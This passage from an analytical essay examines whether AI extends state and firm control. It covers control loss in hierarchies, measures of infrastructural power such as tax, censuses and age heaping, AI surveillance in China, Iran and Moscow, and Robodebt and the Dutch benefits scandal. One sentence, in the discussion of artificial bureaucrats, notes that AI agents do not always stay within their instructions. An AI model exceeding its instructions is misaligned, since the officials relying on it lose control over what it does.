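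One person at the top directs *s* people, who each direct *s* more, and so on. After *n* steps there are *s*ⁿ people. To reach everyone, *s*ⁿ has to equal *N*, so

*n* = log *N* / log *s*

and the share of the instruction that arrives at the bottom is *a*ⁿ.

Suppose a hierarchy has a million people at the bottom, each superior directs ten people, and 90 per cent of an instruction survives each step. An instruction from the top passes through six steps, because 10⁶ is a million, so only about 53 per cent of it (0.9⁶) is carried out. The hierarchy also needs 111,111 superiors, or one for every nine people at the bottom.

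| Span | Survives each step | Steps | Superiors | Arrives at the bottom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 6 | 111,111 | 53% |
| 100 | 90% | 3 | 10,101 | 73% |
| 10 | 99% | 6 | 111,111 | 94% |

Better transmission helps more than a wider span in this example, but only the wider span also reduces the number of superiors.

Unlike the porter in the last section, these hierarchies never reach a point where they deliver nothing. Adding a layer to the first hierarchy multiplies its workers by ten and its useful work by nine, so workers' wages per unit of useful work rise by about 11 per cent. A firm stops growing when that extra cost exceeds what it saves by being large. A ruler who doesn't have to compete on price can tolerate the waste and keep adding layers for much longer.

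### What breaks the assumptions

The formula gives every superior the same span, but real organisations have good reasons to vary it. *The Optimum Span of Control in a Pure Hierarchy* works out which spans minimise the combined cost of wages and slow decisions, and finds that they should widen towards the bottom. Most superiors are at the bottom, so a wider span there reduces their number the most. In the example, if only the lowest superiors direct 100 people each and everyone above them still directs ten, the hierarchy needs 11,111 superiors, a tenth of the original number. The share of the instruction that arrives improves only from 53 to 59 per cent.

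The formula also assumes that a superior with 100 subordinates passes on instructions as faithfully as one with ten, although the first has a tenth as much time for each subordinate. A chain with spans of 100 has fewer steps than one with spans of ten, but it preserves more of an instruction only if more than 81 per cent survives each of its steps.

The value of *a* also varies from order to order. The same minister, working through the same offices, told Stasi officers to recruit more informants and to recruit them gently. The officers were rewarded only for recruiting more, so they did that and largely ignored the demand to be gentle.

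Losses also don't have to accumulate down the hierarchy, because headquarters can send an inspector straight to the bottom, or telephone, and correct what has gone wrong on the way. Calvo and colleagues show that the height of the hierarchy sets no limit on the size of the firm if employees don't know when they are being watched, but may do so if they know. The likely reason is that an employee who might be observed at any moment has to behave well all the time, so a few checks have the effect of many. East Germans were in much the same position with informants, which may be why so few officers could have so wide an effect. This worked for conduct that was easy to recognise as forbidden, such as a strike, but it is less clear how an occasional report could get an engineer to have better ideas.

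Reports coming up the hierarchy get distorted as well. If they too lose a tenth of their content at each step, only 28 per cent is left after a question goes down six levels and the answer comes back up. From Berlin, Mielke could count meetings with informants much more easily than he could judge what anyone had learned from them, which probably helps explain why his ministry rewarded the number of meetings.

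AI could change any of the three quantities. Software that reads and sorts reports could let one officer follow hundreds of informants instead of thirty. A program that gives everyone the same instruction directly could remove most of the steps, though a system that has to interpret the instruction could introduce its own errors. Machines could also do the work of the people at the bottom. If they replaced 900,000 of the million, only one step would disappear and the share arriving would rise from 53 to 59 per cent, but the ruler would need 100,000 fewer superiors and would no longer depend on the cooperation of the 900,000. These last two changes would matter far more than the six percentage points to an organisation that vetted its kitchen staff.

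## How is a state's reach measured, and what would an effect of AI look like?

Political scientists can easily find out how much tax a state collects or when it last held a census. It is much harder to find out how far a decision made in the capital changes what people do in a distant village, which is closer to what Mann meant by infrastructural power. Researchers have mostly used the figures that are easy to get and argued about what they can infer from them.

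### Three readings of Mann's definition

In *State Infrastructural Power* (2008), the political scientist Hillel Soifer finds three readings of infrastructural power in Mann's own definitions. Some scholars take it to mean the capabilities of the central state. Others take it to mean the state's weight in society, so that a state is strong if it changes how people live. Still others look at where in its territory the state's institutions are present.

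A study's findings can depend on which relationship it examines. Soifer compares two accounts of how the Mexican state used schools to transform society. Mary Kay Vaughan looked at how teachers dealt with local communities in the 1930s, while Matthias vom Hau looked at how they dealt with the education ministry. Vom Hau judged the state more successful in some of its goals than Vaughan did. Both could be right, since a ministry may get its teachers to teach something that local communities don't accept.

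Each approach leaves something out. Researchers usually judge capabilities by resources such as money and staff, but a ministry with a large budget may do little outside the capital. A map of government offices shows where the state is present, but not whether anyone behaves differently because of it. Effects on society appear only after the state acts, so they don't distinguish a government that chose to leave schools alone from one that couldn't run them.

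In a note, Soifer suggests multiplying the three, on the assumption that someone could put a number on each:

infrastructural power = capabilities × spatial reach × effects on society

Because the factors are multiplied, a state that scores zero on any one of them has no infrastructural power. But the formula can mislead when only one factor changes. Suppose a state scores 0.4 for capabilities and 0.5 for each of the other two factors, which gives 0.1. If it buys an AI system that doubles its capabilities to 0.8, its infrastructural power doubles to 0.2, even if the system has changed nothing in society. Soifer notes that effects are an odd factor to include, because they come after the state exercises power, while the other two must exist before it does. He attributes this to measurement rather than theory.

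### Tax

The most common measures of state capacity concern revenue. The simplest is tax as a share of gross domestic product (GDP), available for most countries from the early 1970s. A state that taxes its people has to find them, keep records on them, employ collectors it can trust and make people pay.

Hanson and Sigman (2021), in *Leviathan's Latent Dimensions*, explain why tax revenue is a noisy measure of a state's reach. Among states that can tax heavily, revenue mostly reflects their politicians' choices. The mix of taxes is also informative, because an income tax requires detailed records and a skilled bureaucracy, while taxes on foreign trade are easy to collect.

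The same problem would affect any attempt to find an effect of AI in the tax figures. Suppose people owe taxes worth 25 per cent of GDP and pay 80 per cent of what they owe, so the tax share is 20 per cent. Software that finds undeclared income raises the proportion paid to 90 per cent, and the tax share rises to 22.5 per cent. If the government then cuts tax rates by a ninth, the tax share returns to 20 per cent, although the state has become better at collecting tax. The proportion paid would still show the gain, but calculating it requires an estimate of what people owe, including on income the state has never found. Better software could make this proportion look worse for a while, because finding hidden income that nobody had included would raise the estimate of what people owe.

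### An index of state capacity

Hanson and Sigman's own answer is to combine 21 indicators of a state's ability to raise revenue, use force and administer. Their index covers 1960 to 2015 and up to 163 countries in a year. It treats capacity as a hidden quantity and each indicator as an imperfect reading of it:

indicator = constant + (weight × capacity) + error

They also tried models with two and three hidden quantities, but only the model with one gave consistent results. They conclude that the three abilities support one another in practice. That is plausible, but the result may only mean that their data can't separate abilities that sometimes diverge. Soifer had warned against assuming that a state that can tax can also coerce.

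The table shows how closely some of the indicators follow the index. A correlation of 1 means a perfect match, and 0 means no relation.

| Indicator | Correlation with the index |
|---|---|
| Statistical capacity (World Bank) | 0.83 |
| Quality of the bureaucracy (expert rating) | 0.81 |
| Tax as a share of GDP | 0.66 |
| Information capacity | 0.66 |
| Frequency of censuses | 0.59 |
| Military personnel per 1,000 people | 0.26 |
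| Police officers per 1,000 people | 0.03 |
| Taxes on trade as a share of all tax | −0.67 |

The number of police officers in a state is almost unrelated to its score on the index. Hanson and Sigman suggest that weak states may hire more police because they are weak, or that organisation and technology matter more than numbers. If AI let a state police its people just as closely with half the officers, its score would hardly change, even though governing as closely with fewer people is much of what AI is supposed to offer a ruler.

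The index has two other weaknesses for this purpose. First, each indicator's weight stays the same over time. If AI made a census much cheaper, a state would need less capacity to hold one, but a census would still count for as much in the index as it did in 1960. Second, several indicators are ratings by experts, who may rate a country higher because it is rich, and might do the same for a government that talks a great deal about AI.

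The Hanson and Sigman index can't yet show anything about current AI because it stops in 2015. QoG's *Hanson & Sigman State Capacity Index*, a page in the University of Gothenburg's collection of data on government, shows no later years in the version downloaded in November 2025.

### Censuses and registers

Brambor, Goenaga and colleagues (2020), in *The Lay of the Land*, measure only a state's ability to collect and process information, but they follow 85 states from 1789 onwards. They look for a regular census, a statistical yearbook, a civil register of births, marriages and deaths, a population register and a statistical agency. They find that states had more of this ability after giving more people the vote, but not after political competition increased. Research on taxation had found a different pattern, so they argue that the elements of state capacity have different histories. This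 is compatible with Hanson and Sigman's result, because abilities that developed at different times could still occur together in the same states after 1960.

The *Information Capacity Dataset Codebook* (2019), from the STANCE research programme at Lund University that produced the data, scores censuses by fixed rules. A state earns 20 points for a modern census in which officials count people individually, and 30 for a census drawn from a continuously updated population register. After ten years without another census, it loses a point a year. A state that held a modern census in 2000 and none afterwards would have 20 points in 2010, 10 in 2020 and none in 2030.

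Suppose the same state stopped holding censuses because software could work out where everyone lived from phone and payment records. Its census score would fall every year while its knowledge of the population grew. A score can also overstate what a state knows, because a civil register counts whether or not it is accurate. If AI removed a million dead people from a register, the score would not change.

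### Ages that end in 0 or 5

A less obvious measure uses the fact that many people don't know exactly how old they are. In a census they tend to give a round number, so too many people appear to be 30, 35 or 40. Demographers call this age heaping, and the standard way to measure it is Whipple's index. A'Hearn, Delfino and Nuvolari (2022), in *Rethinking age heaping*, give the formula, which uses people aged 23 to 62:

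*W* = 100 × (people who report 25, 30, 35 … 60) / (one fifth of everyone aged 23 to 62)

Eight of the forty ages in that range are multiples of five, so if ages are spread evenly, about a fifth of people, or 20,000 in a population of 100,000, should have one of them. If 30,000 report one, the index is 100 × 30,000 / 20,000 = 150. A population that reported its ages accurately would score about 100, and one in which everybody rounded to a multiple of five would score 500.

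The 10,000 extra people must have misreported their ages, but others guessed correctly. If everyone who is unsure gives the nearest multiple of five, a fifth of them will be right by luck. An index of 150 therefore means that 12,500 people, or one adult in eight, rounded their age, and 10,000 of them were wrong.

*The Art of Counting the Governed* (2013), by Melissa Lee and Nan Zhang, uses age heaping to measure what they call state presence, meaning how much contact people have with state institutions, officials and rules. They use a related index, devised by Robert Myers, that checks all ten final digits and gives the smallest percentage of people who must have misreported their age. The population in the example would score 10. Switzerland scored 0.15 in its 2000 census and France 0.32 in 2006, while Sierra Leone scored 22 in 2004.

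Lee and Zhang think that contact with the state teaches people their age. Laws on voting, conscription and benefits make exact ages matter, birth certificates and identity cards record them, and schools teach people to work them out. In Soviet Central Asia, for example, exact age became important, especially to women, only once the state required people to register marriages and provide evidence of their age. Across 49 countries, those with higher birth registration had less age heaping, with a correlation of −0.72 that falls only to −0.67 after controlling for national income.

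People can have contact with the state without obeying it. Lee and Zhang describe Italians as constantly running into the state even as they devise ways to evade it. Age heaping is therefore better evidence of a state's reach than of its depth.

Age heaping has other explanations. Economic historians have generally read it as a sign of poor numeracy, but A'Hearn and colleagues show that education explains little of the variation in nineteenth-century Italian censuses. Culture also seems to matter. In the Chinese censuses from 1953 to 1982, even largely illiterate country people reported their ages very accurately. Jowett and Li, whose work A'Hearn and colleagues discuss, credit the custom of naming years after animals, which makes a birth year easy to remember. Heaping was pronounced in Xinjiang, a relatively literate province with a large Uighur population that attached little importance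 to birthdays. China in 1982 is one of Lee and Zhang's two most extreme cases of strong state presence for a country's income, but at least part of that result may be due to the custom of naming years.

Lee and Zhang's approach holds up reasonably well across many countries but is less reliable for any single one. A'Hearn and colleagues report that a later study by the pair, covering 120 countries from 1960 to 2010, found that heaping was systematically related to government effectiveness, control of corruption and revenue.

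The measure would be of little use for detecting an effect of AI in rich countries, where almost no heaping remains. In poorer countries, AI could make it unreliable. A census worker who invents the inhabitants of a village he hasn't visited may give himself away by choosing too many round ages. Software that filled in missing ages could produce a smooth distribution, and the index would then look as if officials had met everyone. *Population Census, State Legibility, and Politics of Data in China* (2024) distinguishes the information a state collects from the distortion officials add when they report it. (Legibility, the political scientist James Scott's term, is how far a ruler can identify and record the people, property and activities under its rule.) AI could improve the collection or the reporting, or only make either look better.

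### Differences within a country

All these measures usually give one figure for a whole country, although states are often strong in some regions and nearly absent from others. In *Measuring State Capacity in Contemporary Latin America* (2012), Soifer considers three ways of dealing with this. Studying a single town or district reveals little about the national state. Calculating the share of the population or territory the state reaches leaves out how much it does in each place. Soifer prefers to combine an average score with a measure of how much places differ from it, although this too loses the details of any particular place.

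Two countries can have the same average score of 0.5 even if one scores 0.5 everywhere and the other scores 0.9 in the cities and 0.1 in the countryside, with half its population in each. If AI raises the second country's urban score to 1.0 and its rural score doesn't change, its average rises to 0.55. A national index would show a stronger state, but the gap between city and countryside would have grown from 0.8 to 0.9. This could easily happen if the software depends on records that the state keeps well only in cities.

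Soifer scores security, revenue raising and basic services separately and then multiplies the scores, so a state can't make up for failing at one by excelling at another. A state that scores 0.9, 0.1 and 0.8 has an average of 0.6 but a product of only 0.07. If AI helped mainly with revenue and raised that score from 0.1 to 0.5, the product would be five times as high, while the average would rise only to 0.73.

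To measure a state's reach in smaller areas, researchers often use local road density, and they could also use the distance to the nearest government office. Lee and Zhang note that mothers in remote places may not register a birth if they have to travel to do it. But distance would no longer be a good measure of the state's reach if people could register a birth by speaking to a program on a phone.

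Language could be as much of an obstacle as distance. Zhang and Lee (2020) argue in *Literacy and State–Society Interactions in Nineteenth-Century France* that people who could read and write the language of administration found it easier to deal with the state. A language model that translated forms and letters might reduce the difficulty for people who had not learned that language. They would then have more contact with the state, but neither the literacy rate nor the number of offices would reflect the change.

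### What better evidence would look like

*State Capacity as Power* (Lindvall and Teorell, 2017) defines state capacity as the strength of the causal relationship between the policies a state adopts and the outcomes it intends. On this definition, AI adds to capacity only if the same policy comes closer to its aim with AI than without it. Counting the government departments that use AI is a less useful starting point because it measures resources. A department may have bought a system that its staff ignore, or one that does what an older program already did.

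Lee and Zhang point out a difficulty with definitions of this kind. A ruler who knows that nobody will obey a law is unlikely to pass it, so which laws exist depends partly on what the state can already enforce. AI might therefore first change what governments attempt. A state could begin to tax small cash businesses that it had always left alone, and do it badly. The share of its policies that succeed would then fall even as its reach grew.

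The fairest test would keep the policy fixed. If a tax authority introduced an AI system in some districts a year before others, researchers could compare the share of owed tax that people paid in each district, the share of eligible people who received a benefit, and the number of wrong decisions. They would also need to count the staff and contractors in each district.

Some tests of a state's reach don't rely on official records. Hanson and Sigman use a study by the economist Alberto Chong and colleagues, who sent ten undeliverable letters to each of 159 countries to see whether the post office would return them. About 60 per cent came back, after an average of 228 days, and each extra point on Hanson and Sigman's index was associated with a return rate about 21 percentage points higher. A researcher could similarly send identical applications to local offices before and after they adopt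 AI, and record which ones get the right answer and how quickly. This would measure what happens at the bottom of the hierarchy, where control loss shows up.

Research on earlier improvements in states' information suggests that the effects of AI would vary. *No taxation without informational foundation* (vom Hau, Peres-Cajías and Soifer, 2023) compares countries and traces the histories of Argentina and Chile, and finds that better information helped states develop their ability to tax. But *The Limits of Information Capacity* (2026), a study of the land register that France drew up under Napoleon, argues that the effect on revenue may stay local when politics is unstable. Phillips's *Measuring State Self-Legibility in the Digital Age* uses government databases to examine how well states can read their own schools and clinics, comparing different records of the same school. It finds that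 little changed for a school or clinic after it became legible to the state.

*Fiscal legibility and state development* (2024), on colonial Mexico, suggests that part of the effect may come through a change in who governs. Rulers who know little about local revenue often let local elites govern for them, much as Mann's emperors did. As rulers learn more, they can monitor these elites better, and replacing them with state agents becomes more attractive. Rulers who have done so have more reason to pay for censuses and tax offices, which give the state still more information. If AI worked this way, it might first change who collects the tax, and the yield might rise only years later.

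### When a firm owns the infrastructure

Soifer notes that work on civil wars has raised the possibility that groups other than states can have infrastructural power. A firm with millions of users could have it too, but state indices would not include the firm's own reach, and might count what a state achieved using the firm's systems as the state's own power.

*Infrastructural Power and the State in the Age of Geoeconomic Competition* (2026) argues that Mann's influential concept needs re-evaluation. Stokols and Kollar (2025) give one reason in *Extended state infrastructure power in an age of networked competition*. From field research in Taiwan and Thailand, they found that what a state can achieve with infrastructure depends on negotiation with large firms that have their own interests. Taiwan's position owes much to the chipmaker TSMC, and in Thailand the conglomerate CP Group won state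 contracts with the help of its connections to China. They call the result "extended state infrastructural power".

The same could apply to a government that runs its benefits system on a company's AI model. The company would in some ways resemble the landlords on whom emperors relied, because the state could not carry out its decisions without the company. A government can change supplier more easily than an emperor could replace a province's landlords, though perhaps not quickly. To tell how much of the reach belongs to the state, one would have to know how many benefits it could still pay in the month after the company withdrew its model, and how many more staff it would need to do so.

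## Can AI give a state detailed control without large numbers of officials?

To control in detail what people do, a state has to observe them, interpret what it observes, decide what to do and enforce the decision. AI has made some of these steps much cheaper, and how many officials a state still needs depends on the others.

For a simple rule, all four steps can run with hardly any staff. *Artificial intelligence and the state* (Törnberg, Söderström and colleagues, 2025) mentions a Danish system that tracks licence plates and fines vehicles that break local emission standards. Such a system needs little attention because every car has a number and an owner, applying the rule takes no judgement, and a fine is easy to send.

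*To Repress or to Co-opt* (Xu, 2020) describes how the Golden Shield, a Chinese police surveillance system, helps to stop petitioners, who travel to higher authorities to complain about local ones. When a blacklisted petitioner books a bus, train or air ticket to the provincial capital or Beijing, the system notifies the local police, who send officers to stop the journey. Software detects the booking, and almost nothing needs interpreting because the petitioner's name is already on a list. But an official had to put the name there, and officers still have to go out to stop the petitioner.

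| Step | What software can do now | What still needs people |
|---|---|---|
| Observing | Record faces, number plates, locations, payments and posts | Installing and repairing equipment, and hearing what it can't |
| Interpreting | Match faces and names to lists; sort, translate and summarise text | Checking doubtful cases |
| Deciding | Apply fixed rules; rank people by risk | Setting the rules, judging unusual cases, hearing appeals |
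| Enforcing | Refuse a ticket, stop a payment, issue a fine | Searching, arresting, dispersing crowds |

Observing people became easy before the other parts of state control did. Törnberg and colleagues describe a move from surveys to sensors. A survey needs people to answer questions, whereas phones, cameras and payment systems record continuously, often without anyone noticing. The state may still struggle to use these records. In the Norwegian tax administration, one of their examples, the law, the organisation and the existing databases all made it difficult to introduce AI.

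Software can enforce a decision by itself when people need something the state can withhold. During the pandemic, a colour code on a Chinese citizen's phone could determine whether they were allowed to travel, enter public places or even leave home. Officials could confine someone by changing an entry in a database, as long as somebody checked phones at the door.

### Reading what the state collects

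Interpretation used to be the hardest step to expand. The Stasi's few officers in Perleberg received thousands of informants' reports a year, and digital surveillance produces far more text than that. Suppose a security service collects a million messages a day and an official needs 30 seconds to read each one. Reading them all would take more than 8,000 hours, or about 1,000 people working eight-hour days. If software filters out 99 per cent of the messages, about ten people can read the rest.

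Keyword search software has done some of this sorting for years. It finds the words on its list regardless of who uses them or why, and it misses complaints phrased in other words. A language model can follow an instruction in ordinary language, such as to find messages in which people seem to be arranging to meet about unpaid wages. It can do this in many languages and summarise what it finds. It can also go through old material that nobody had time to read, so an official with a new question can search messages from five years ago. It still makes mistakes, especially with irony or slang that a group has just invented, and the ten readers are there partly to catch them.

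Törnberg and colleagues think that AI changes how states use information, as well as how fast they work. A state that relies on statistics has to decide in advance which categories matter, such as age, occupation or nationality, and then fit people into them. Developers train a neural network, the technology behind current AI, on past cases with known outcomes. The training procedure adjusts millions of numerical weights until the network's answers match those outcomes, without anyone specifying which features to use. In their terms, governments move from variables to patterns and from rules to associations. For example, one pilot programme inspected restaurants because residents were searching online for symptoms of food poisoning.

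This could make a population legible without the standard forms and fixed categories that states used to impose. It also makes decisions harder to dispute, because an unnamed pattern is harder to argue about than a rule that ties a benefit to nationality. Amazon removed gender from the data it gave a recruitment system, but the system still inferred it from subtle cues and rejected women. According to Törnberg and colleagues, this went unnoticed for years.

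Törnberg and colleagues conclude that AI "uproots the very foundation of politics". That seems too strong, because critics who can't read a network's weights can still compare how often it rejects men and women, and argue about the result. They also present statistics and AI as ideal types that coexist in practice, and offer their claims as hypotheses. But the difficulty is real for a person the system has turned down, because the official at the desk may have no reason to give.

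### Automating officials' discretion

Rules never settle every case, and officials use their own judgement for the rest. This judgement, which students of public administration call discretion, has been one of the main reasons a state needs many trained people. Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025), in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, ask what would happen if software could exercise it. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which they define as AI that matches or exceeds people at all decision-making tasks.)

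They start from earlier work that divides government AI into tools that produce or simplify data, tools that support an official's decision, and systems that decide alone. For narrower AI, that work advised automating only clear, repetitive and fairly simple decisions. Most of the more than 1,000 uses in a US federal inventory begun in 2023 involved handling data or supporting decisions. With AGI, they argue, an "artificial bureaucrat" would be the usual choice for most government tasks. In their example, several AI agents take over a policy analyst's work. One reads licensing rules, another checks case law and a third asks outsiders for data, while a human administrator approves or rejects the recommendation. People would keep tasks such as in-person welfare assessments and delicate diplomacy.

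An agency might then become a single system that copies itself as needed. In the control-loss model, this would remove most of the steps between the top and the bottom. Bullock and colleagues also suggest that AGI could pass instructions from legislatures to agencies more reliably. Both gains depend on AI agents staying within their instructions, which they don't always do.

Bullock and colleagues also see dangers, even if AI is obedient. Many laws are tolerable only because officials don't enforce them every time. In 2022, for example, the US road safety regulator made Tesla recall driving software that rolled through stop signs, as human drivers regularly do at empty junctions. If cameras and software noticed every small offence, "perfect enforcement" could become oppressive without any change in the law. Control would also pass to very few people unless governments deliberately built in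 ways to share it, and they consider such concentrated control incompatible with a free society.

Their argument is about AI that can do everything an official does, and they give reasons to think that the gain in control might be smaller than it looks. In one field trial, a model identified fraudulent firms, and inspectors confirmed that the firms didn't exist. But the tax department followed up late and inconsistently because it had no clear procedure for acting on the model's warnings. Citizens can also use AI to build complicated financial structures or false identities, and their AI agents may produce more activity than a government can follow. One of the three, Samuel Hammond, had earlier imagined in *AI and Leviathan* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2023) slow governments retreating while private bodies took over much of the monitoring.

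### What happened in China

China offers better evidence about actual control, because its police bought a great deal of AI and the purchases were recorded. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) combines data on 9,267 reported protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020 with almost three million government contracts. About 28,000 of these contracts were purchases by police and other security bodies from facial-recognition AI firms.

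Beraja and colleagues found that unrest in a place led its police to buy more facial-recognition AI in the next quarter. A changing economy might produce both more protests and more money for software, so they also looked at unrest linked to the weather, which affects whether people gather outdoors but has no other obvious effect on police purchases. The results were similar.

When the weather favoured protest, there was less unrest in prefectures (the level of government below the province) whose police had already acquired more AI, which suggests that the software worked. AI bought by public hospitals, schools and banks didn't have this effect, so the result probably doesn't just reflect richer or more modern places. Police departments that bought more AI later hired fewer officers and shifted towards skilled desk jobs.

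This is the clearest sign so far that AI lets a state control people with fewer staff, but it concerns new recruits and only one kind of control. The unrest figures come from news reports, which the state can censor. Beraja and colleagues reply that local unrest is not usually censored and that their figures are close to Radio Free Asia's. They also say their findings don't mean China's stability rests mainly on AI. As with the Stasi, fewer protests are evidence of restraint but don't show that people are committed.

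Xu's study suggests instead that digital surveillance can increase staffing and spending. It compares around 2,860 counties before and after the police completed parts of the Golden Shield. The first phase, which linked population databases to identity scanners in hotels, internet cafés and stations, was ready in about 40 prefectures by 2005 and in the other 280 later. Counties in the early group then spent more on police, prosecutors and courts than they otherwise would have, and less on welfare and agriculture. The central government paid for most of the system, so the rise in local spending was not just for equipment. The second phase added street cameras in 660 pilot counties and districts between 2008 and 2012, and arrests of political activists rose there.

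Xu's explanation is that a dictator who can't tell determined opponents from mildly discontented citizens has to keep everyone fairly content, for example with schools and pensions. Once surveillance identifies the determined opponents, it is cheaper to arrest them and spend less on everyone else. A state that observes more therefore finds more people to stop and needs officers to stop them. This may be why Xu found higher spending while Beraja and colleagues found less hiring. The two studies also cover different periods and technology, and a budget that includes courts can grow while police recruitment falls.

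In *The Sentinel State*, which he discussed with Cheung (2024), the political scientist Minxin Pei argues that political control in China depends less on facial recognition and GPS tracking than on the people who work for a Leninist surveillance state.

Surveillance might also cause less resentment when machines replace human watchers. *The Unintrusive Nature of Digital Surveillance and Its Social Consequences* (Xu, 2023) describes an experiment that varied what college students in two regions of China learned about surveillance operations. Digital surveillance was less likely than in-person surveillance to undermine their trust in other people, which Xu attributes to the absence of a human intruder. A camera gives people no reason to suspect their friends, whereas East Germans had to wonder which of their neighbours was reporting on them. The students were reacting to information, though,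 and people may feel differently after years of being watched.

The effect on behaviour may not last either. Chen and Zhan argue in *Does digital surveillance boost citizen compliance* that constant monitoring makes people in China comply in everyday matters by regulating themselves and observing one another, but that this effect weakens as they get used to the monitoring and reconsider how risky it is to disobey.

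### Visas, headscarves and the Moscow metro

Democracies have begun to use AI in similar ways. On 6 March 2025, Axios reported that the US State Department had started "Catch and Revoke". The programme was meant to use AI to help review the social media of tens of thousands of student visa holders for evidence of alleged terrorist sympathies after Hamas's attack on Israel. The computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian discusses it in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *How AI and surveillance capitalism are undermining democracy*.

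AI's main contribution here is to interpret the posts. The students had already written them, and the government can withdraw a visa without first finding its holder. Without AI, reading everything that tens of thousands of people had posted would have taken a large staff. But deciding whether a post expresses sympathy for terrorism, or only anger about a war, requires judgement that is difficult to check at this scale. The Axios report was about the programme's aim, so it is weak evidence of how well the software read the posts. Venkatasubramanian also writes that the US immigration enforcement agency, ICE, uses medical and financial information that people had given the government under a promise of privacy. In that case, the state learned more about people by using old records for a new purpose.

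Iran shows the limits of such methods. After the protests that began in 2022, the government installed AI street cameras to detect women who broke the headscarf rules. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) reports that women kept defying the rules in public, and that the cameras could not prevent millions of people in all 31 provinces from joining the uprising of January 2026. The government survived because it still had large numbers of armed men, including foreign militias, who were willing to fire live ammunition at people, and the number of dead may exceed 30,000.

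The technology works much better on people whom the police can already name. The Moscow metro's Sfera system lets passengers pay by showing their face, and Tech Policy Press' *Researchers Detail How AI Systems Can Enable Authoritarianism* cites a finding that police used it to identify people who had taken part in earlier protests. According to Anastasopoulos and Lian, AI can confirm who someone is when the state already has a suspect, but is far less reliable at picking out "risky" people from millions of ordinary citizens.

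### Robodebt and the Dutch benefits scandal

A state can apply a decision to hundreds of thousands of people and be wrong about them, as Australia's welfare agency did between 2015 and 2019 with a debt-recovery scheme known as Robodebt. The scheme used no AI in the modern sense. It compared the income people reported each fortnight while claiming benefits with the annual income in their tax records. When the two didn't match, it often assumed that people had earned the annual amount evenly over the year.

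Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the other half, correctly reporting no income. Averaging the A$26,000 over the whole year makes it look as if the person earned A$1,000 in every fortnight on benefits and hid it, so the agency asks for money back. Claimants had to disprove such debts, sometimes with payslips from years before.

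Staff had previously investigated about 20,000 such mismatches a year. With automation, the agency sent out about 20,000 notices a week. When a federal judge approved a settlement in 2021, he put the unlawful debts at no less than A$1.76 billion, claimed from about 433,000 people. The software had worked as designed, but the design wrongly treated an average as proof, and the agency had removed the staff who checked each case and were most likely to notice the error.

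Checks by officials did not prevent the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority wrongly treated some 26,000 parents as fraudsters, according to early official estimates. Later counts were higher. From 2013 the authority scored applications for risk with a model that learned from past cases and used nationality as an input. Officials then inspected the high-scoring applications. The penalties were harsh because the authority applied the law on an all-or-nothing basis, so a missing signature or a small unpaid contribution could cost a family the whole year's benefit. The highest administrative court accepted this reading until 2019. Many families had to repay tens of thousands of euros, and the government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

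Törnberg and colleagues cite the Dutch fraud detection system for its "infamous inaccuracy", but a more accurate model would still have sent officials to families whose small mistakes carried ruinous penalties. Bullock and colleagues hope that more capable AI would take account of circumstances. They partly blame simple software for the high audit rate among poor American families who claim a tax credit, because it targets returns that are easy to process. More capable AI might well have spotted someone who had lost a job halfway through the year, but it could hardly have corrected the Dutch rule on penalties, which ministers and courts supported.

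### What frightened people reveal

Even a state with sensible rules has to find the few people it is looking for. Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that AI can't do this reliably in a dictatorship, partly because real opponents are rare. In their example, a system that is 99 per cent accurate scans a million people, ten of whom are real threats. It finds nearly all ten but also flags 1 per cent of everyone else, about 10,000 innocent people. Checking each of them for an hour would take one officer 1,250 working days.

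More accurate software would change this arithmetic, though they say that no amount of processing power can. The same example shows how accurate the software would have to be. The table assumes that the system finds all ten.

| Innocent people flagged | Number out of a million | Real threats among those flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 1 in 1,001 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 1 in 101 |
| 0.01% | 100 | 1 in 11 |
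| 0.001% | 10 | 1 in 2 |

A language model could also review the 10,000 by reading everything the state holds on each of them. If it wrongly flagged only 1 per cent, 100 would remain, which a small office could handle. But this works only if the second system makes different mistakes from the first, and both might wrongly flag a journalist who often talks to dissidents.

The rulers also have to choose how suspicious someone must look before the police act. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this the "autocrat's calibration dilemma". If the threshold is low, the police punish many innocent people, who learn that obedience doesn't keep them safe, and if it is high, the police miss real opponents. They think China has swung between the two, tightening at sensitive moments and then loosening abruptly, as when it dropped most pandemic controls in December 2022 after nationwide protests.

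Sceptics also object that the information is poor. Frightened people don't say what they think. They use coded words, move to private chats or leave their phones at home, so a model trained on their past behaviour soon goes out of date. Officials distort the data as well, playing down trouble when their superiors want calm and exaggerating threats when they want vigilance. In 2022, officials in Henan province reportedly turned the health codes of bank depositors red to stop them travelling to a protest over a banking scandal. Anyone in Beijing who relied on those codes would have wrongly seen the depositors as a health risk.

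One reply with some merit is that the state should ignore what people say and collect more data on what they do. A person can easily praise the government online, but avoiding phones, cameras and electronic payments for months is much harder, and someone who suddenly stops using a phone may attract attention. Such data can reveal that people are gathering, or that a known activist has left town. Together with the deterrent effect of being watched, that may be enough to reduce protests without predicting who will protest, which would reconcile the findings of Beraja and colleagues with the objections of Anastasopoulos and Lian.

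More data helps much less with finding opponents whom nobody suspects. A contented citizen and a careful, discontented one may travel, shop and telephone in the same way. To tell them apart, a model needs examples of people who turned out to be opponents, and more detailed records of everyone else don't provide any. The database of political prisoners that Xu used contains 4,531 usable cases from 2006 to 2017, or one or two per county. It surely misses some, and the police have their own files, but those contain only people who had already come to their attention. A model trained on these files would learn to recognise the kind of person the police already suspected.

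Xu, who is more confident that surveillance solves the ruler's information problem, concedes that repression may lead citizens to hide their views even more. Xu expects rulers to respond by hiding repression, so that people have less reason to be careful. But a state that hides its surveillance loses much of the deterrence it gets when people believe it sees everything.

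## Does algorithmic management give firms deep control over dispersed workers?

A firm has an easier task than a secret police force because it knows its workers by name, can define what it wants from them, and can stop paying them. But when they work far apart, it faces the same problem that kept soldiers from supervising a million scattered farms, which is that someone has to be there to see what each person does. Algorithmic management, the use of software to assign, monitor, evaluate, reward or dismiss workers, might solve this problem. Ride-hailing and delivery are good tests because drivers and couriers work alone and rarely deal with a manager.

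### A driver's shift

Apps differ between companies and cities, and their owners often change the rules. The shift described here combines details mostly from studies of Uber and Lyft in the 2010s, which *Algorithms at Work* (Kellogg, Valentine and Christin, 2020) reviews.

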